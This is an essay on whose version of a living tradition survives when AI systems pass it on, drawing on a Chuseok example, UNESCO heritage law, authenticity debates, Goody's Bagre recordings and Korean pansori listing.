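# Whose version of a tradition is preserved when AI passes it on?

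## What is a living tradition, and where does AI enter its transmission?

A living tradition is a practice, belief or skill that people still carry on and change as they pass it on. Languages, crafts, festivals, recipes and songs can all be living traditions. For most of history, people learned them from other people, such as a parent, a neighbour or the master of a workshop. People now also learn about them from AI systems that answer questions, translate and teach, and what these systems say about a tradition depends on the sources they draw from.

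Many Korean families lay a table for their ancestors on the morning of Chuseok, the autumn harvest holiday. Suppose a student has to lay it for the first time. The student's grandmother places the fish with its head to the east. A great-uncle, who lays the table in another branch of the family, points it west, and neither has ever thought the other was wrong. The student doesn't want to call either of them at six in the morning and asks a chatbot which way the head should go. The chatbot answers "east" and adds a reason. The student points the head east and, some years later, teaches a child to do the same.

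The student is fictional, but families do have this disagreement. *추석 차례상차림 놓는법, 음식 순서 위치 총정리* (조, 2026), a guide on a Korean news site, describes families who remember differently which way the fish head points and which row holds the jujubes and chestnuts. They lay the table only twice a year, so even someone who learned the places last time can hesitate. The guide then sets out a single arrangement in five rows, from rice cakes on the side of the ancestral tablet to fruit at the far edge. This arrangement will match what some grandmothers do but not others.

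The grandmother and the great-uncle are both bearers, people who practise a tradition and can pass it on. East and west are two versions: a version is one form of a story, rite, ruling, word or technique among several that bearers accept. Acceptance is what separates a version from a slip. Transmission is the passing on itself, which includes showing, explaining, correcting, and letting the learner get it wrong for a while. (Whether one version can be more authentic than another is in dispute, but bearers differ either way.)

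The rite is also changing. According to *열 집 중 일곱 집 “차례 안 지내요”* (2026), a report in the Korean newspaper 서울신문, 27.3% of households planned to hold it at Chuseok in 2026, down 13.1 percentage points in one year. More than half of the tables were simplified, but apples and pears were still essential. A description of the custom that was correct ten years ago could therefore mislead someone today about how much food to put out, while still being right about the fruit.

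### What the UNESCO treaty protects

The main international law on living traditions is the *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage*, which UNESCO adopted in 2003 and the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office reprinted in 2024. Article 2 defines intangible cultural heritage as the practices, expressions, knowledge and skills, along with the associated objects and places, that communities, groups or sometimes individuals recognise as part of their own heritage. According to the article, this heritage passes from generation to generation, gives people a sense of identity and continuity, and is "constantly recreated by communities and groups in response to their environment", their history and their interaction with nature.

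If heritage is by definition re-created, a practice does not stop being heritage just because it has changed since one's grandparents' day. There is no original version that it has to match. The treaty does set one limit, which is that it considers only heritage compatible with human rights, mutual respect among communities and sustainable development.

The part about recognition came from a small group of Dutch experts in 2002, according to *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO's 2003 Convention* (Smeets, 2025). Smeets, a former secretary of the Convention, took part in the group's work. UNESCO's brochure for general readers, *What is Intangible Cultural Heritage?* (2011), states that without the community's recognition, nobody else can decide that a practice is its heritage.

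Nearly every state has joined the treaty. The ICH NGO Forum (2026), a network of non-governmental organisations that work with it, counted 185 member states in June 2026. States nominate practices, which the treaty's officials call "elements", for UNESCO's lists. Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists* (2026) reports a total of 903 elements in 161 countries after the December 2026 session in Xiamen. One of the new entries is Chinese cuisine, which suggests how many versions of a tradition a single entry can cover.

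The treaty defines only three terms: intangible cultural heritage, safeguarding, and "States Parties". It does not define "community" or "transmission", though experts wrote six glossaries for it between 2001 and about 2010. The drafters decided against attaching a glossary because they expected ideas to develop and wanted the treaty's interpretation to be able to change with them. Smeets considers this both an asset and a liability, since loose terms leave the treaty open to hasty reinterpretation. The meanings of bearer, version and transmission given above are therefore working definitions that do not come from the treaty.

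### Keeping a record and keeping a practice

The treaty's second definition, of safeguarding, is more useful for judging what an AI system does. Safeguarding means "measures aimed at ensuring the viability of the intangible cultural heritage", which include documentation, research, teaching and revitalisation. Recording a practice is therefore one way of helping to ensure that people continue it.

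UNESCO's earlier idea of safeguarding was different. In its 1989 Recommendation on folklore, the first international legal text in the field, safeguarding mostly meant documenting and archiving, along with protecting researchers' interests, as Smeets notes. The later view gives the main role to the people who practise the tradition. The Dutch Centre for Intangible Cultural Heritage's *What is meant by ‘safeguarding’ intangible cultural heritage?* explains that practitioners do the safeguarding themselves, and that it does not mean keeping a practice as it was in the past. Even a place on UNESCO's lists achieves little by itself. 褚 and 刘 (2026), in *联合国教科文组织非遗大会首次在中国举办*, quote UNESCO's Director-General telling the Xiamen session that the real goal is to safeguard and pass on. The Director-General's example was Yimakan, the storytelling of the Hezhen people, which moved in 2025 from the list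 for practices in urgent need of safeguarding to the ordinary one.

If nobody told the Yimakan stories, the practice would be dead even if a library held film of every performance. A custom can also thrive without ever being written down.

At the Chuseok rite, some families read a written address to their ancestors. *추석 축문 쓸 때 조상 '호칭'과 제주 이름부터 맞추세요, 예시만 베끼면 틀립니다* (윤, 2026) describes people who copy a sample address from the internet, find that the ancestors' titles or names do not fit their own household, and have to write it again. 윤 explains that the writer has to work out which ancestor the rite is for, what the date is and who is leading it, so filling in names on a sample isn't enough. The sample can be an accurate record of one family's address without passing on the ability to write one, which is the part that has to survive.

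Fossilization is the fixing of a changing practice in one recorded or officially approved form. UNESCO warns in its brochure that heritage people fail to nurture risks being lost, or "frozen as a practice belonging to the past". The brochure also describes Sbek Thom, a Khmer shadow theatre with leather puppets, which was a ritual activity in the fifteenth century and has since become an art form. Fixing it in its fifteenth-century form would have preserved the ritual but prevented it from developing into an art form.

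A record begins to fossilize a tradition only when people treat it as the rule and check the grandmother's table against the guide, rather than the other way around. How often this happens is an empirical question. AI makes this checking easier, and to understand how, it helps to know where a chatbot's answer comes from.

### How a language model arrives at "east"

Most chatbots run on a language model, an AI system that its developer trains on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Four sets of material shape its answers, and different people choose each one.

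The first is the training text. The developer gathers a huge amount of writing, including web pages and books, removes duplicates and spam, and applies filters that score pages for quality. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting what comes next in a passage. The developer's engineers choose the sources and filters, but much of the selection happened earlier, because some people wrote about their customs and most did not. For example, 조's guide is on the web, while the grandmother has never published anything about fish. The text also ends at some date, so if many households drop the rite after that, the change will be late to reach the model through this source.

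Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. After the first stage, a model will continue a text but won't reliably answer a question, so the developer trains it on sample conversations. Raters, who may be people or another AI model, then follow the developer's guidelines to compare answers and mark the better one, and training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. A rater who has never seen a Chuseok table can judge whether an answer is clear and polite, but not whether it has the fish facing the right way. If raters tend to prefer a short, confident answer to one that explains how families differ, the model will learn that preference and apply it to customs that no rater looked at.

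Many systems then add retrieval. When the student types the question, software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds a few passages to the model's input before it answers. Which passages it selects depends on whoever built the collection or designed the search ranking, and partly on publishers who write their pages to rank well. Retrieval can partly make up for outdated training text, but it can also make the answer depend on a single highly ranked guide.

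The operator's instructions come last. An operator is the business or institution that builds a product on the model, such as a museum, a school or a supermarket that sells holiday food. It writes instructions that the model receives with every question and that users usually can't see. These might require two-sentence answers or set a particular handbook as the authority. A clan association could instruct its chatbot to follow the clan's own customs, and the chatbot might well then favor the great-uncle's way.

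The student also has some influence, because asking "Which way should the head go?" assumes there is one way, unlike asking "How do families in our region do it?" Still, no one in this process has to consult a bearer. Bearers contribute only if they have written something that passed the filters, or if a developer or operator decides to ask them.

### Archive, translator and tutor

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe language models as "reservoirs and conduits" of cultural information, and mention teaching as one of their uses. They argue that these models are never neutral, because their biases affect what gets emphasised and what gets marginalised. The paper is a research agenda based on theories of cultural evolution. It gives good reason to expect an effect but doesn't measure its size, which will vary with what the system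 is used for.

People who ask an AI system what a custom is are using it as an archive. The system can draw only on what somebody has recorded and digitized, and it then condenses that material into an answer. A human archivist can bring out five folders that contradict one another and let the reader interpret them, while a chatbot usually returns a few paragraphs in one voice, which may leave out the contradictions.

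When the system translates, its choice of words also sets the dialect and level of formality. The Chuseok rite, *charye* in Korean, can be translated as "ancestor worship" or "memorial rite", which make different claims about what the family is doing. That difference matters a good deal to a Christian relative deciding whether to take part. When translating into Korean, the system will probably use the standard written language, because there is far more of it to train on than any regional speech.

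A tutor decides what to teach first and what counts as a mistake. Suppose the student lays the table the great-uncle's way, photographs it and asks for corrections. If the system replies that the fish should be turned round, it is marking the western version as wrong, not just leaving it out. The choice of version probably has the most effect in this role, because it changes what the learner does as well as what they read. One chatbot may play all three roles in a single conversation.

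Heritage institutions have only started to deal with this. The Korea Times described the Busan Declaration of July 2026 as the first major global heritage accord to formally address AI. The declaration calls for accuracy, context and inclusivity in digital work, but it mainly covers heritage sites, where, unlike with a living tradition, a copy can be compared with a building.

### Why some version always comes out

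No one in the story intended to promote placing the fish facing east. The developer wanted a helpful model, the raters wanted clear answers, and the guide's writer wanted to save readers trouble that morning. Their choices still favored one version, because the fish has to face some direction and a short answer has room for only one.

The way a model produces text can further favor the more probable version of a tradition. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software picks one. Suppose that after training, "east" has a probability of 0.7 and "west" 0.3 (invented figures). Operators can often adjust a setting called temperature, T, which makes the chance of each word proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. With T at 1, a student would hear "east" 70% of the time. At 0.5 the chance is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.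 As T approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%. The minority version, which would have appeared in three answers in ten, then disappears from the answers, although the model still assigns it a probability of 0.3.

The system could reply that families differ. That is often a better answer, but the system still has to choose which differences to describe, which to put first, and where to stop. It will probably leave out a third custom that only a few villages keep. The system could also tell the student to ask an elder. This comes closest to leaving the choice with the tradition's bearers, but it doesn't help a student who has no elder left to ask.

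Human teachers also select what they pass on. The grandmother teaches east and never mentions west, but her choice reaches one household and the great-uncle's reaches another, so both versions survive. A widely used model can give both households the same answer. Han and colleagues raise the possibility of feedback loops, in which people learn from AI systems whose developers then train new ones on what those people write and do. They suggest that such loops could make cultures more alike. If the student posts a photograph of the finished table, with the fish pointing east and a line about how to lay it, the post may end up in the next model's training text.

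## Can a living tradition have an authentic version?

A chatbot that always answers "east" does little harm if east is the true form of the custom and the great-uncle has been getting it wrong. If the great-uncle's version is also right, the chatbot is helping to erode a real part of the tradition. Which is true depends on what makes a version authentic, meaning a true instance of the tradition. Heritage experts have argued about this for decades, starting with buildings.

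### Original wood

The strictest view comes from the conservation of monuments. Its best-known statement is the *Venice Charter* of the International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS), drawn up by architects and conservators in 1964. Article 9 requires restorers to respect the old material and authentic documents, and to stop where guesswork begins, because an old building is evidence. If a mason replaces a worn medieval carving with a handsome new one, later visitors can't see what the medieval carver did, and they may not realise that the carving is new.

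This rule is sensible for a stone church, but Ise Jingu, Japan's most revered Shinto shrine, does not meet it. Every twenty years, carpenters put up new buildings beside the old ones, and workers then pull the old ones down. *Ise Jingu*, by Japan's ministry of land and transport (MLIT), dates the custom to 690 and lists two main shrines and fourteen affiliated ones. The latest round began in 2025. It will use more than 10,000 cypress trees and include more than 30 ceremonies and festivals, according to the Associated Press's *Photos show historic Japanese shrine that is torn down and rebuilt* (2025), which also reports that the deity will move into the new shrine in 2033. Newsday puts the cost at $390 million.

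Few people conclude from this that the shrine is a fake. The design, rites and carpentry skills carry on, and the carpenters would have far fewer chances to teach those skills if the buildings stood for centuries. But even this continuity has a gap, because nobody rebuilt the inner shrine between 1462 and 1585, during a long period of civil war.

For a living tradition, applying the strict view to the original form instead of the original material rarely helps, because nobody knows what the original form was. There is no picture of the first Chuseok table, and few families would feel obliged to copy the table if one were found.

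In November 1994, 45 experts met in the Japanese city of Nara to find a test of authenticity that could handle cases like Ise. ICOMOS's *The NARA document on authenticity* (1994), which came out of the meeting, builds on the Venice Charter but rejects fixed criteria, because judgments about heritage differ "from culture to culture, and even within the same culture". Instead, people should judge each piece of heritage within its own culture, and may consider its use, techniques, setting, or "spirit and feeling" as well as its materials. By this standard, Ise can be authentic in its techniques and its use. The experts still called authenticity the essential qualifying factor in judging heritage. Herb Stovel, one of the document's two editors, also suggested that assessors update their findings as values change.

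The Nara approach stops outsiders from applying a European standard to a Japanese shrine. It leaves the decision to people better placed to make it, but gives them little guidance on what to look for. This makes it less useful within a single family. The grandmother and the great-uncle share a culture, and knowing that they should judge the fish by Korean standards doesn't help them decide what those standards are.

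### Should anyone worry about authenticity?

UNESCO is blunter about living traditions. In 2015, the committee that runs the 2003 Convention adopted twelve Ethical Principles in Windhoek, Namibia, which appear in UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018). The eighth calls for respect for heritage's "dynamic and living nature" and continues: "Authenticity and exclusivity should not constitute concerns and obstacles". Experts at a second Nara meeting in 2004 had already agreed, in the Yamato Declaration, that authenticity as conservators apply it to buildings is not relevant to heritage that people constantly re-create.

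If a festival has to look old to get funding, its organisers have a reason to stop changing it. *Back to the Future or Knowledge Reborn* (Stuhldreier and Fredriksson, 2026) describes a harsher form of this pressure, in which Indigenous people have to display a culture from the distant past before others will recognise them as Indigenous and grant them rights they already have in law. When their claim rests on authenticity, living in the present counts against them.

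Treating a tradition as exclusive to one group also causes trouble. Chao, in *Unesco's ethical Principles for safeguarding intangible cultural heritage* (2017), traces the Principles to "El Condor Pasa", a 1970 hit for the songwriter Paul Simon. Many people recognised the melody as a Bolivian folk song, and in 1973 Bolivia asked UNESCO for an international instrument to protect folklore. But a Peruvian composer had written a version in 1912, based on a song from the Andes, and Peru has claimed it as national heritage. Others consider the melody common to all of Latin America. Bolivia had a fair complaint about outsiders profiting from folk music, but a ruling on which country had the real song would have done little for the people who play it.

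The international lawyer Federico Lenzerini appears to take the opposite position. *Intangible Cultural Heritage: The Living Culture of Peoples* (2011) argues that authenticity is one of the things that constitute such heritage, alongside constant re-creation and the community's own recognition. Lenzerini ties authenticity to the link between a practice and the identity of the people who carry it on, so it doesn't require them to keep an old form. Bearers can then change a dance as much as they like. But if a tourist board cuts the dance to eight minutes for a hotel stage, the link weakens, even if every remaining step is centuries old.

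Many bearers care about this difference. In 2002 New Zealand's arts council launched Toi Iho, a trademark for work by artists of Māori descent. The council decided in 2009 to stop investing in it, and Māori artists took it over. The mark certifies who made a piece and that it is of good quality, but not how old the design is, so a carver can use it on a new pattern. These artists want buyers to be able to tell their work from imitations, but that doesn't mean they want Māori art to stay the same.

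The Ethical Principles also depend on the idea. Under the tenth, communities should have a significant role in deciding what threatens their heritage, including its "misrepresentation", and a practice can be misrepresented only if something true can be said about it.

The eighth principle seems best read as a limit on outsiders. Chao points out that it is the only one of the twelve without the word "community", but the preamble offers the whole set as good practice for governments, organisations and individuals whose actions affect heritage. On this reading, an official shouldn't withhold support from a festival because it has changed, but a dancer may still say that the hotel show isn't the real thing. UNESCO and Lenzerini would then hold similar views, because both reject old form as the standard.

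### Traditions that are younger than they look

Historians have given another reason to be wary of old form, which is that it is often not old. In *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, Hobsbawm defines an invented tradition as a set of ritual or symbolic practices that instil values through repetition and so imply continuity with the past. The continuity is largely fictitious. The best-known example is Hugh Trevor-Roper's chapter on the Scottish Highlands. It credits the short kilt to an English ironmaster of the eighteenth century and dates the system of one tartan per clan mostly to the nineteenth. (Other historians dispute the part about the ironmaster.)

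Hobsbawm separated invented traditions from custom, which can change as people need it to, and wrote that nobody has to revive or invent old ways that are still alive. Even a tradition with an invented history can be a real practice. Medieval clan warriors did not wear their clan's modern tartan, but Scots do marry in kilts, learned to do so from their parents, and would notice if someone wore one back to front.

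Another problem is who gets to say what counts as heritage. In *Uses of Heritage* (2006), Laurajane Smith calls the dominant way of talking about heritage the "authorized heritage discourse", in which experts and state bodies define it as old, impressive and mostly material things that they are qualified to look after. This crowds out other people's ideas of heritage. On a project with Waanyi women in Queensland, Australia, Smith had come to record sites, but the women spent much of their time fishing. They were back in a place that mattered to them and were passing on its stories, so Smith came to see the fishing as heritage work that an inventory of sites would have missed.

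Official recognition can also change a tradition. Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett argued in *Intangible heritage as metacultural production* (2004) that listing a practice as heritage produces something new, because the practice gains a second life as an exhibit of itself. In 2001, for example, UNESCO proclaimed its first nineteen "masterpieces" of oral and intangible heritage, among them Japanese Nōgaku theatre and Kutiyattam, a Sanskrit theatre from Kerala in India. The two had developed separately, for different audiences, but their performers now also represented the heritage of humanity. They had a title to advertise and foreign visitors to satisfy, which gave them new reasons to perform even if the performances themselves stayed the same.

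Even if no version is original, a version can still be wrong. If the chatbot told the student to stand the fish on its tail, the grandmother and the great-uncle would both object, and they would be right. Statements about the past can also be wrong, as with the medieval tartans. These two kinds of error need different evidence. Bearers can settle whether something is a true instance of their tradition today, but they have no special authority over what happened in 1300. Establishing that requires documents, objects or a well-attested line of memory.

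### Descent, acceptance and function

Descent is one of three possible tests of authenticity. A version passes if people learned it from earlier practitioners, who had learned it from others. South African law relies partly on this test. Stuhldreier and Fredriksson explain that a 2019 act protects Indigenous knowledge only if an Indigenous community developed it and passed it down through generations, and it is associated with the community's cultural and social identity. Knowledge that stops meeting these conditions falls into the public domain.

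A test of descent rules out a dance that a hotel manager has just made up, but it has trouble with degrees of change. Sotho costumes in South Africa once had shells on them and now have glass beads, which European colonisers introduced. Stuhldreier and Fredriksson use this case to show that a strict search for origins would mean removing everything that arrived after colonisation, which is impossible and which hardly any wearer has asked for. Mistakes can also pass the test. If a child mishears a line of a song and later teaches it to their own children, the misheard line will count as traditional by descent after three generations.

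Under the acceptance test, a version is authentic if the bearers recognise it as one of theirs, which is close to how the Convention defines heritage. The beads pass, as do east and west, and the misheard line passes once singers stop correcting it. The test allows for disagreement, since it doesn't require bearers to accept only one version. Its weakness is that people may accept a version because a ministry printed it in a schoolbook, or because they have never come across another.

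The remaining test is continuity of function: whether the practice still does for people what it used to do. Chao ties the viability of heritage to the meaning a community finds in it and the social functions it performs. This test best explains what is wrong with the hotel show, which has lost its purpose even though the steps are correct. But it would disqualify Sbek Thom, the Khmer shadow theatre, for having become an art form. It can also be too loose. A family that replaced the Chuseok table with a video call and a minute's silence might honour its ancestors just as sincerely, but few people would say it had held the same rite.

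Acceptance by a tradition's bearers is the best main test of the three, because the other two, descent and function, go wrong mostly when they overrule the bearers. Any claim about a version's age still needs evidence of descent, and if a version has lost its function, that is a reason to ask the bearers again whether they accept it. Their acceptance also means more when they know the alternatives.

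### When a model makes the picture

AI can now produce an image of a festival or a video of a dance that no one performed. *Synthetic Authenticity and Audience Trust in AI-Generated Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2025) introduced the term "synthetic authenticity" for such content, which algorithms generate in imitation of traditional heritage. The researchers analysed two Chinese projects, an AI museum run by the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike and a series by the news site Guangming Online, and interviewed people about them. Audiences trusted the content more if it looked traditional, had an expert's voice-over and was clearly labelled as AI-made. They trusted it less if the pictures were too polished or seemed detached from the culture.

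A traditional look and an expert's voice are easy to add to a dance that no community has performed, and neither is evidence that a dance was handed down, is accepted by a community or serves a function there. The interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that viewers judge largely by appearance and reputation.

A Swedish case in *Digital Cultural Heritage, AI, and Authenticity* (Stuhldreier, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026), a special issue of the journal Culture Unbound, supports the same conclusion. At the Swedish Holocaust Museum, visitors ask a survivor on a screen questions, and software picks the best match from the survivor's filmed answers. AI generates none of the footage. Aavaranta and colleagues studied the installation using 40 group interviews and notes about 406 participants. They distinguish essential authenticity, which rests on evidence that one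 can check, from relational authenticity, which visitors feel in the encounter. Some visitors thought one of the survivors, Tobias Rawet, was an AI-generated character or a composite of several witnesses. Yet most participants trusted the narratives whatever they believed about the AI, and one said this was because a museum was behind the exhibit.

The museum eventually took the word "AI" out of its publicity because people thought it meant that the testimony was fabricated. But in the Chinese study, disclosing the use of AI raised trust. The two results are compatible if it helps to explain exactly what the machine did, as in "AI matched your question to a filmed answer" rather than just "AI experience".

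Survivor testimony is a personal record, not a practice that others carry on. An Indonesian study in the same issue looks at something closer to a tradition with several versions. Atmadiredja and colleagues analysed 1,654 of the 2,741 comments they collected on four posts by AI Nusantara, a TikTok account that uses AI to picture Indonesian history. One post showed Gajah Mada, a general of the old Majapahit kingdom, "based on his statue". The model kept the statue's crossed arms but gave him a younger, softer face and added a crown and necklaces. The researchers' software classed 592 of the 1,001 comments on this post as negative and 409 as positive.

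Nobody knows what Gajah Mada looked like. One scholar pictures a well-built man with a moustache and curly hair, and a well-known cultural figure describes him as thin. The commenters mostly went by a stocky, round-faced, clean-shaven version designed by Muhammad Yamin, a former government minister, because it is the one that schools teach. In rejecting the AI's picture as inaccurate, then, many of them were comparing it with an official image that is itself a guess. This is Smith's authorized discourse at work inside the acceptance test. (The positive and negative labels are crude, and the commenters need not be people who tell stories about Gajah Mada themselves.)

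The hardest case for the tests is knowledge that a community has lost and wants back. A model can learn from the surviving fragments and propose what is missing, usually in several slightly different forms. Stuhldreier and Fredriksson argue that community members have to choose among these, and soon, because the people best able to judge are often elderly. A test of strict descent would exclude the result because nobody handed it down, but Stuhldreier and Fredriksson would give it the same protection as other traditional knowledge if the community endorses it. Their argument is legal and conceptual, and they note that real cases are scarce.

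If a community takes up a reconstructed planting song and sings it every spring, it becomes their song, much as the kilt became Scottish. But their endorsement can't show that their ancestors sang it, because the people who could have confirmed that are dead. The song can be authentic and still need a note identifying which parts came from an AI model, so that a grandchild doesn't cite it as evidence of how people farmed in 1800.

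An ordinary chatbot answer needs the same care. When the student's chatbot answered "east", the direction came from real grandmothers. The chatbot may have invented the reason it added, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that no family ever gave. The student will probably pass on both. If enough students do, most bearers will come to accept east, together with the reason, and will never have heard of west. A researcher who then applied the acceptance test would conclude that the chatbot's original answer was right, even though chatbot answers had helped to produce that acceptance.

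## What happens to a practice once one version is recorded?

Books and tape recorders could narrow a tradition long before chatbots existed. The British anthropologist Jack Goody saw his own book about the Bagre of the LoDagaa people in north-western Ghana begin to narrow that tradition.

The Bagre is an association that people join through a series of ceremonies, starting around August and continuing through the dry season. The long recitation that accompanies the ceremonies is also called the Bagre. A Speaker performs it in short rhythmic phrases, which Goody wrote down as lines. The part called the White Bagre mainly goes through the ceremonies in order. The Black Bagre is more philosophical and tells how human beings came into the world and learned to live in it.

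### One Bagre out of many

Goody took down a first version of the Bagre in 1949, as Goody and Gandah recount in *The Third Bagre* (2002). Benima Dagarti dictated it over about ten days, away from the ceremonies, because nobody could have written it down during one and there were no portable tape recorders yet. The Clarendon Press published it in 1972.

By then Goody had gone back with S.W.D.K. Gandah, a teacher and politician from the same settlement, Birifu. They arrived in 1970 at the wrong time of year, so Gandah persuaded relatives to perform outside the chief's house. Goody, who had never joined the association, ran the tape recorder from a hut nearby. The relatives also performed a Funeral Bagre, which should be performed only when a member dies, and people later blamed misfortunes on this. Recordings of real ceremonies followed, some of them in Gomble and Biro, two outlying parts of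 Birifu.

| Recording | White Bagre (lines) | Black Bagre (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Birifu, dictated in 1949 | 6,133 | 5,515 |
| Birifu, staged in 1970 | 3,940 | 5,764 |
| Gomble, at a ceremony | 1,204 | 2,781 |
| Biro, at a ceremony | not recorded | 1,646 |

The Gomble White Bagre is about a fifth as long as the first one. Some of that gap may come from the method, since a person dictating for ten days may have more time to elaborate than one reciting to a room full of initiates. The two shorter Black Bagres are a better comparison, because the headman of Biro recited both, a few days apart. The second was about 40% shorter. Much of the content was similar, but even small details changed. Both recitations list the stars, but the Gomble list has the stones of the chief's granary where the Biro list has the head blacksmith.

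The ideas also changed from one Speaker to another. In the first version, one of the two original men visits heaven and sees God create a child, and beings of the wild then teach people most of what they know. In the 1970 version, human beings largely invent their own culture. In the Gomble version, God comes down in person and hands the first man a hoe and some axes. The versions explain the origin of human skill differently, and a reader with only the 1972 book would have taken the first explanation for the belief of the LoDagaa.

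The biggest difference was in Lawra, about ten miles north of Birifu. The main recitation there was a legend of 3,724 lines about how the Kusiele clan reached its land. The clan's ancestor, Kontol, leaves home to find farmland, sees signs of buffalo, realizes there must be water nearby, and settles, all without a god's help. Goody found nothing like this legend in Birifu. The Black Bagre was almost missing from the Lawra recordings, which he put down partly to a machine that failed. Local people still considered it all the same Bagre, and members from one place could attend the other's ceremonies as full members.

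The ceremonies varied much less. People knew their order by heart and soon corrected anyone who got it wrong. So the Bagre had rules that people enforced, but those rules left Speakers free to rethink the creation of the world.

Once Goody's version was published as a book, some literate LoDagaa came to see it as "the real one". Keith Hart, another anthropologist, quotes Goody's recollection of friends who had grown up in a small village without books and become university lecturers. They saw the published version this way because Goody had made it with old men they had never known. Goody had to explain to them that "my version was chance" and that, with enough time and money, there could have been a hundred others.

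Their trust in the book is understandable. In the Gomble and Biro recitations, the Speaker opens by calling on the forefathers who recited before, and says that only children are left, who fumble the recitation. A text taken from a dead elder fits that view. No elder had left a transcript before, so nobody had been able to check how many mistakes the elders made themselves.

### How a record becomes the rule

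The Bagre and other cases suggest five steps by which one recording can fossilize a practice.

1. Someone records one version, often because of who happened to be available. Colonial administrators in Africa took down stories on their verandas, often from their own African subordinates, according to Austen (1990), in *Africans speak, colonialism writes*. The choice was not always pure luck. Missionaries tended to leave out tales that offended them, and some asked people direct questions about creation and then presented the answers as if they were established stories.

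2. The version loses its setting. A dictated text has no audience, no drumming and no second Speaker waiting to take over. It may lose more than that. In 1954 a French researcher's assistants tried to record the Sunjata epic, about the founder of the medieval Mali empire, during a ceremony at Kangaba in Mali. They stood some way from the hut where the bards were reciting and probably whispered a text into the microphone themselves, so as not to disappoint their employer. That is the view of Jan Jansen, in *The Sunjata Epic*, who describes the result as a hybrid that includes stories from the Koran and Genesis.

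3. The record travels further than any performer, and its reputation travels further still. Carola Lentz (2019), in *Class and Power in a Stateless Society*, recalls that most of the educated people she met in Goody's old research area had not read his ethnographies. They held strong opinions about them anyway, based on what others told them he had written.

4. People start to treat the record as the standard, as Goody's friends did. A version that differs from it now looks like a mistake.

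5. Someone with authority uses the record to correct living performers. The performers adjust, pupils learn the adjusted form, and later recordings agree with the first one.

The evidence on the Bagre stops at the fourth step. The friends who preferred the book were readers, and there is no sign that anyone used it to tell a Speaker he was wrong. Many of Lentz's acquaintances were willing to say that Goody was wrong, at least about their ethnic names and their chiefs.

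The fifth step is plausible on other grounds. Albert Lord, who studied singers of epic poetry, pointed out in *The Influence of a Fixed Text* that once singers have access to written texts, those fixed versions can influence the tradition. He contrasted Homer, a singer in a living oral tradition, with the later rhapsodes who performed Homeric poetry. Writing also seems to create the wish for exact repetition. Without a text, people can't easily tell whether two recitations match. Goody, Fara and Patterson (1998), in *Memory in Oral Tradition*, argue that word-for-word memory is more typical of literate cultures than of oral ones, where people often have no use for it.

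### Marks for tradition

The fifth step is easier to see in South Korea, because the state attached titles and money to it. In pansori, one singer tells a long story through song, speech and gesture, accompanied by a single drummer. Master singers used to prove themselves by adding new scenes or styles. Yates-Lu (2019), in *Aligning tradition and creativity*, traces what happened after officials listed pansori under a new cultural property law in 1964.

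The system's guiding principle was *weonhyeong*, or "original form". Officials first listed particular singers' renditions of episodes from one story. In the 1970s they began listing entire stories, each in the style of a particular line of teachers and pupils, and appointed "holders" to pass them on. A singer who wanted to become a holder had good reason to sound like the previous holder. In one published scheme for testing candidates, traditional style counted for 50 of the 100 marks for singing, accurate words and rhythm for 15, and expressive power for 10.

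Critics call the result "photographic sound", meaning blind imitation of one's teacher. Versions outside the listed lines declined, and few young singers wanted to learn them. Commercial records also encouraged a taste for consistency. A set of pansori albums that began to appear in 1989 came with notes praising the singers for hardly varying from one recording to the next, which might have been a criticism a century earlier.

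The version treated as the original form sometimes included later material. Officials chose Bak Rokju in 1971 as the first holder of *Heungboga*, one of the five core stories. The story's final section had dropped out of the repertoire by the early twentieth century, and critics object that Bak re-created it decades later. Under the old system, a pupil who left that section out would have counted as departing from tradition.

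Ganggangsullae, a women's song and dance that the state also listed, changed even more. Women used to perform it under the full moon for as long as they liked, stopping to joke and singing whatever they felt like. Bak Byeongcheon turned it into a thirty-minute piece for the 1972 National Folk Arts Contest, where most of the judges came from the committee that decided on listings. Bak later called the result "my composition" and hoped someone would bring back the old style.

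The law was only one cause. Pansori was also competing with a popular form of musical theatre, and its supporters promoted full-length performances partly to win back an audience. UNESCO recognised pansori only in 2003, so it can't have started the process. Listing also did some good. Pupils who learn to imitate a teacher perfectly still learn to sing, and Yates-Lu credits the law with saving many art forms that might otherwise have died out.

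In 2016 a new law replaced "original form" with "exemplary form", a change meant to allow more variety. Writing three years later, Yates-Lu saw little or no difference in how people treated pansori. By then, singers, teachers and judges had all grown up with the old rule.

Close repetition can also come from the performers themselves, rather than from officials or recordings. In Kela, a village in Mali, the Diabate family of bards keeps its version of the Sunjata epic highly standardised without a written text. The family considers itself the owner of the words and forbids anyone to record a live performance. Jansen argues that scholars had exaggerated how freely such bards improvise. The Diabate bards have decided for themselves how much their epic may vary, with more say than a pansori singer had before a committee. The Bagre Speakers also decided for themselves, but with a very different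 result.

### When the record is all that is left

People can also use records to revive a practice. Wampanoag, an Algonquian language of what is now Massachusetts, had gone without fluent speakers for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird and other Wampanoag people began to revive it in 1993. They worked from the Bible that the missionary John Eliot published in the language in 1663, and from deeds, wills and letters that Wampanoag people had written themselves. They used related languages to help fill the gaps. Baird's daughter grew up speaking Wampanoag.

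The last fluent speakers of Myaamia, the language of the Miami people, had died by the 1960s. Daryl Baldwin, a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, started learning it from word lists as an adult. The linguist David Costa had pieced the grammar together from written records, some made by French Jesuits around 1700. Baldwin and his wife raised their children with the language.

Performances are harder to recover, because a transcript leaves out much of the movement. Korean mask dance dramas declined sharply under Japanese rule from 1910 to 1945, and war and poverty then interrupted most of what was left. *The Bawdy, Brawling, Boisterous World of Korean Mask Dance Dramas* (Saeji, 2012) describes how people reconstructed many of them for state listing, largely from the memories of the elderly but also from folklorists' transcripts and photographs. One drama, Gangnyeong Talchum, had no former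 performers to ask, and Saeji thinks the present version is probably an idealised picture of what people once performed.

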